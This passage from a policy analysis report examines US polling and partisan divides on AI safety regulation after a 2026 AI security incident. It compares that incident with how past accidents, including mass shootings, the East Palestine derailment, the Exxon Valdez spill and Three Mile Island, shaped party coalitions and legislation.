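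Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared most about safety. Respondents' left-right position affected neither their support for regulation nor the kind they preferred.

That finding is compatible with the party gap of more than 20 points in the Annenberg surveys. Lundgren and Tallberg combined seven countries, so a division found only in the United States could disappear in the average. They also measured whether people wanted regulation in principle, whereas Annenberg asked Americans to judge what "the government" had done, at a time when Republicans ran it. A loyal Republican may answer Annenberg's question partly as a judgment of Trump.

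If perceived risk drives support for regulation, an incident should move voters of either party to the extent that it makes AI seem more dangerous. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power, where opinion has responded strongly to major events. But Quinnipiac's figures for expected harm barely changed between March and September. Quinnipiac asked about daily life, so it may have missed a growing fear of rare disasters.

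### Why majorities do not bind legislators

In Annenberg's summer survey, 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 9 percent thought it had done too much. Most of the Republican members of Congress whom NOTUS classified that June were positive about AI. The two measures are not equivalent, but Republican legislators were evidently much less interested in regulation than their voters. Karol found a similar mismatch on same-sex marriage.

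This difference carries little electoral risk for legislators because few people base their vote on AI. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Some 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, including a quarter of the electorate who thought so but ranked other issues higher.

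The incidents do not seem to have made AI a higher priority for voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that in mid-September, at the height of the laboratories' warnings, AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. The result is more credible because the poll was for an organization founded by Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, who would presumably have liked a higher ranking. The November exit polls are not comparable, because they combined AI with data centers.

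Question wording can also determine whether a poll finds a majority. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might allow a country like China to take the lead. Only 43 percent chose limited regulation as the bigger risk, 33 percent chose strict rules, and 23 percent were unsure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose limited regulation (48 to 42 percent), although a difference that small could be due to chance.

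When Quinnipiac described the downside of safety standards as slower development, 86 percent of respondents accepted it. In the same survey, 69 percent said it was important to stay ahead of China. Mike Johnson and Lori Trahan could therefore each cite majority support from this survey.

Organizations that pay for polls have reasons to choose one wording over another. The AI Policy Institute called its report *The AI Safety Majority* and emphasized the choice between mandatory standards and deregulation. Thune and Trump preferred voluntary standards, which fall between the two, so voters who rejected deregulation had not necessarily rejected the Republican position.

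Voters also have weak opinions on whether the federal government or the states should lead on AI regulation, the question that divides Congress most. When Annenberg asked in the spring, 57 percent of Democrats chose the federal government and 15 percent chose the states. Among Republicans, 47 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and more than a third were unsure. A legislator who blocks a safety bill over preemption is unlikely to anger many voters in either party, even if most of them want a bill.

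### Which party voters trust on AI

The partisan gap is much wider when a question names politicians. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said that Kamala Harris would do better than Trump on AI regulation, a gap of 65 points, compared with 24 on whether the government had regulated too little. The 65-point gap was still smaller than the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do."

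If so, Trump's dismissal of AI danger as a "hoax" on September 14 should have mattered. The *Trump and AI* poll began the next day, and 73 percent of Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation. Two days may have been too short for his message to spread, and there is no earlier reading to show whether the share had already dropped. But Trump had not persuaded most Republican voters that safety was a Democratic concern.

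The same poll suggests why this did not put him in much danger. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of his work as president. On his handling of AI, 40 percent approved, 18 percent disapproved, and 42 percent were unsure. Many also saw no conflict between his priorities and theirs. When asked what Trump put first, 28 percent said safety and 30 percent did not know. Republican members of Congress could follow Trump without most of their voters noticing a disagreement, while a member who broke with him would attract attention.

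Democrats gained a modest advantage from the issue. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51 percent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent preferred Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead in September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put the lead at 42 to 29 percent among registered voters.

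Yet in Labow's survey, taken at almost the same time as Quinnipiac's, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered that answer. Many of those who gave the Democrats their 13-point lead in Quinnipiac's poll may therefore have been choosing the party they distrusted less.

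Voters also distrusted both parties on AI before the break-in. In a March NBC News poll, a plurality said neither party was handling AI policy well, according to Political Wire's *Most Voters Are Wary of AI* (2026). By October, most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said neither the administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). A Republican voter could criticize Washington in this way without preferring the Democrats.

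### What the polls cannot show about cause

Quinnipiac's two surveys cannot isolate the effect of the break-in because too much else happened between March and September, including the laboratories' warnings and the election campaign. The incidents may still have had an effect even though expected harm did not change, since good experiences with AI products could have offset new fears.

The figures by party are harder to interpret because the people who call themselves Republicans change over time. If Republicans worried about AI started calling themselves independents, Republicans as a group would look less worried even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. This could have happened in 2026, when Trump's approval was low.

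An experiment like the one by Jungherr and colleagues, but about the break-in, could avoid both problems. It would measure the effect of learning about the event, though not of months of argument about it.

Jones's daily survey, which was planned to run until at least June 2027, could also help. Before the break-in, Jones predicted that average support for AI development would fall to +0.01 by December 2026 if the existing trend continued. A sharp drop after July 21 would be evidence that the break-in mattered, especially if it appeared before the September warnings. But Jones recruits only about 330 people a month across all parties, so the survey would probably miss a small Republican shift, though it could detect a large one.

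## What accidents in other fields did to party coalitions

Congress has had less than five months to respond to the Hugging Face break-in, and polls taken since then are too imprecise to detect a small shift among Republicans. Mass shootings, train derailments, oil spills and nuclear accidents have longer records, which show what parties did in the years after these events. Each differs from AI in ways that limit the comparison.

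### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Mass shootings are common enough to study statistically, and their timing is close to random. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) examined 169 shootings between 1989 and 2014 that each killed at least four people, including at least three who were neither related to nor romantically involved with the killer. They collected the 20,409 firearm bills that legislators introduced in the 50 states from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They compared the change in a state's legislation after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period.

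A shooting affected the legislative agenda, raising the number of firearm bills by 15 percent in the following year, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Luca and colleagues paid people to judge whether each enacted law loosened or tightened gun rules, based on summaries that left out the state, year and party.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican-controlled legislatures | Democratic-controlled legislatures |
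|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | +48% | +11% (not significant) |
| Firearm laws enacted | +32% | +7% (not significant) |
| Laws that loosened gun rules | +115% | Fewer (not significant) |
| Laws that tightened gun rules | No significant change | No significant change |

The results fit absorption, but mostly among Republicans. They already favored looser gun rules and passed more laws loosening them, while Democrats did not measurably tighten theirs. Republican legislators' own remedy for shootings was to arm more of the potential victims. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state passed a law letting teachers carry guns, which a Republican legislator said "allows the good guys to stop the bad."

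The 115 percent increase is from a low base, since an average state passed a loosening law only about once every four years. Luca and colleagues also left nearly half of the laws out of this part of the analysis because the readers disagreed about them.

Very deadly shootings may have a different effect. After shootings that killed ten or more people, states controlled by either party passed more laws tightening gun rules, although this result rests on only 11 cases. For example, Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 less than a month after the Parkland shooting, a year before it allowed teachers to be armed.

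The comparison between states also misses national responses. In 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a modest gun law with the votes of 15 Republican senators, including their leader, Mitch McConnell.

Republican legislatures apparently did not loosen gun rules to win over voters near the shootings. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf 2021) found that a mass shooting cost Republicans 1.7 percentage points of the vote in the county where it happened. Luca and colleagues suggest that gun owners' organizations may matter more, because supporters of gun rights were more likely than their opponents to write letters and donate money.

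Absorption should be weaker on AI than on guns. The parties took their positions on AI recently, and AI companies have money but no mass membership like the National Rifle Association's. However, AI incidents, like shootings, can be used to argue for opposite remedies. OpenAI's conclusion that defenders need more advanced models resembles the argument for arming teachers, and a legislator could cite the same break-in to support fewer restrictions on developers.

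### The East Palestine derailment

In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Nobody died, but residents soon reported health problems. The next month, Ohio's two senators, Democrat Sherrod Brown and Republican JD Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act, which would raise safety standards and fines for railroads.

President Biden's administration supported the bill, and Trump endorsed it two days before the Senate Commerce Committee voted that May. The Spokesman-Review's *Bipartisan, Cantwell-backed rail safety bill informed by Spokane officials advances* reports that Vance told fellow Republicans the sponsors had already made "a number of concessions to the rail industry." The committee approved the bill 16 to 11, but only two of its 13 Republicans voted for it, according to The Columbian's *Cantwell wise to make safety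 focus of rail bill*.

The bill then needed 60 votes on the Senate floor. All 51 members of the Democratic caucus supported it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate taps brakes on rail safety bill ahead of Sherrod Brown election*. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, later counted only seven Republicans who publicly supported the bill, leaving it two votes short. Opponents feared it would raise prices and disrupt energy shipments.

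Cantwell blamed Republicans and railroad executives, but Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, controlled the floor schedule and did not call a vote. Brown and Vance were both confident of reaching 60 votes, according to NOTUS's *Why the Rail Safety Push Stalled Out in Congress*, and a vote would have tested their count. By mid-2024, leaders of both parties had electoral reasons to let the bill die. E&E News' *Rail safety bill likely doomed despite high-profile backing* suggested that Schumer might not want to give Vance, by then Trump's running mate, a success, and that Republican leaders might not want to help Brown win reelection. The missing Republican votes were probably the larger obstacle, since the bill also had to pass a Republican-majority House.

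The railroads reasonably objected to part of the bill. The Association of American Railroads (2026) complained of "extraneous mandates under the veil of safety" that had little to do with accidents like East Palestine. The bill would require two-person crews, for example, but the East Palestine train had three people aboard when an overheated wheel bearing failed. The AI Kill Switch Act is a similarly poor fit for the Hugging Face break-in.

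Cantwell and seven other senators, four of them Republicans, reintroduced the bill in 2026. That May, Trump urged the House Transportation Committee to add it to a large highway bill. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that he was seeking union support for Republicans in the midterms. The committee voted 54 to 11 to add it, even though its Republican chair, Sam Graves of Missouri, said the rail provisions would cost billions.

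At the same meeting, only five Republicans on the committee voted for a separate amendment to require human inspections of railroad tracks, according to Roll Call's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* (2026). The percentages for House Republicans below are approximate because they combine Roll Call's account with the membership list of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026).

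| Committee vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway Safety Act, Senate, May 2023 | 14 of 14 (100%) | 2 of 13 (15%) | 85 points |
| Railway Safety Act amendment, House, May 2026 | All (100%) | About 70% | About 30 points |
| Human track inspections, House, May 2026 | 30 of 31 (97%) | About 14% | About 82 points |

Trump's endorsement plausibly explains why the two House votes differed, since the same members voted on the same day. But the measures also differed, and railroads have invested in automated inspection, so Republicans may have liked the second amendment less on its merits. Trump had also endorsed the bill in 2023, when he was out of office, and few Republicans on the Senate committee followed him. His endorsement seems to have had more influence once he was president. That fits the Danish research on party leaders and suggests that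 many Republicans could follow Trump if he changed his position on testing frontier models.

Even a president's support has not been enough to pass the rail safety bill. In July 2026 the administration asked the Senate to attach it to an extension of highway programs, but *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reports that the Republican chair of one of the committees involved was leaning against doing so. The extension Trump signed on September 2 continued existing policy. *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats* (Datoc and Sivak, 2026) reports that on November 21, nearly four years after the derailment, Cantwell was still calling the bill a priority for the new Senate.

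The Railway Safety Act is a reason not to read much into a Republican and a Democrat sponsoring an AI bill together. It had an agreed text, whereas Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar never agreed on one in the stalled Senate talks. But rail unions want two-person crews partly because the rule protects jobs, and Trump wanted those unions' support. No comparably large group of workers has such a direct interest in how frontier models are tested.

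### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Television showed blackened beaches and dying seabirds for weeks. In August 1990, Congress gave final approval to the Oil Pollution Act by votes of 99 to 0 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House. A Democratic Congress had written the law, and President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed it.

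The act made companies pay more for spills, created a cleanup fund and required new tankers to have double hulls. It passed unanimously even though it imposed these serious duties on a powerful industry.

But Congress had argued over oil spill legislation since the mid-1970s, and Rep. Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat, had introduced the House bill eight days before the spill. One of the main obstacles was preemption. Oil and shipping companies wanted a single federal limit on liability, and House members had been more willing than senators to override stricter state laws. The final act let states impose additional liability.

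The spill evidently made it harder to hold up a law over the preemption dispute. It may not have been decisive alone, because more tankers spilled oil off California and Texas while Congress was still negotiating. The long dispute also divided the chambers more than the parties. On AI, those two divisions overlap much more.

Congress was also less partisan in 1990. That year it passed a major revision of the Clean Air Act by 401 to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate, without an accident on the scale of the *Exxon Valdez* to prompt it. Some of the agreement on oil spills therefore reflects that lower partisanship, and a similar spill today might produce a more divided vote.

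Members of both parties accepted strict rules for tankers without changing their minds about where companies should drill. The spill stalled a proposal to allow drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, but in 1995 a Republican Congress approved drilling there in a budget bill that President Clinton vetoed. The coalition against sexual deepfakes was similarly narrow.

### Three Mile Island

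On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling and partly melted down after mechanical failures and operator errors. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died immediately, but around 140,000 people left the area. The accident resembles the Hugging Face break-in more than the other cases do, because people were frightened mainly by what could have happened.

In polls by CBS News and The New York Times, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in July 1977 to 46 percent in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident. The polls were almost two years apart, so the accident may not explain the whole drop. Approval fell to 34 percent after the much worse Chernobyl accident in 1986.

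Congress shifted its position less. In November 1979, the House rejected Representative Ed Markey's proposal to stop issuing construction permits for nuclear plants for six months. Democrats held a large majority, so many of them must have opposed even a short pause.

The parties' platforms diverged quickly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In July 1980, Republicans called for faster use of nuclear power. A month later, Democrats promised to retire nuclear plants in an orderly way as alternatives became available. But in their 1976 platform, Democrats had already called for keeping dependence on nuclear power to a minimum. The accident seems to have widened a division that environmental groups had helped to start.

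That division had ended by June 2024, when the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a package that included measures to speed up the licensing of new reactors. Only Markey and Bernie Sanders voted against it. Democrats had come to see nuclear power as a way to limit climate change, which mattered more to them than the memory of the accident.

Much of the response to Three Mile Island did not require a new law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had authority over every commercial reactor, and it tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. Utilities also founded an institute that inspected plants and compared their performance. The six companies that signed the White House agreement on AI made voluntary commitments too, but no federal regulator has comparable power to stop them. Congress would have to create one, which gives opponents many more chances to block the response.

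### Which conditions mattered

| | Mass shootings | East Palestine | Exxon Valdez | Three Mile Island | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cause | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible damage | Many deaths | Chemical fire, no deaths | Miles of oiled coast | Very little | Very little |
| Party divide beforehand | Wide | Moderate | Narrow | Moderate | Wide |
| Organized opponents | Gun-rights groups | Railroads | Oil and shipping companies | Nuclear industry | Some AI companies and investors |
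| Ready bill | Yes, on both sides | Within a month | Yes | No main bill | Yes |

Four kinds of accident are too few to show which condition mattered most, and the judgments in the table are rough, but the comparison does make some explanations less convincing. Having a bill ready is not enough, since the rail sponsors had one within a month and it did not become law. Organized opponents do not always win either, since the oil and shipping companies did not get the preemption they wanted.

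Agreement about what caused an accident does not guarantee agreement on new rules. Republicans and railroads accepted that a wheel bearing had failed in East Palestine but still disputed whether the proposed rules were worth their cost. Double hulls on oil tankers were easier to defend because voters could understand how a second layer of steel might keep oil in a damaged ship.

The size of the existing party divide fits the outcomes better. The parties started closest on oil spills, where they agreed unanimously, and furthest apart on guns, where Republican legislatures moved further in the direction they already favored. By this measure AI safety is a difficult case, though its party divide is newer than the one on guns and may be easier to close.

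An AI accident that killed people could still change the outcome, because it would put much more pressure on Mike Johnson and Trump than the break-in did. The Florida age limit and the 2022 federal law both followed shootings with many victims, and in each case Republican leaders let the bill come to a vote or supported it themselves.

Any of this could take time. The Oil Pollution Act became law almost 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, even with public anger, a ready bill and little partisan opposition. On the same schedule, a law prompted by the July 2026 break-in would be enacted in December 2027.
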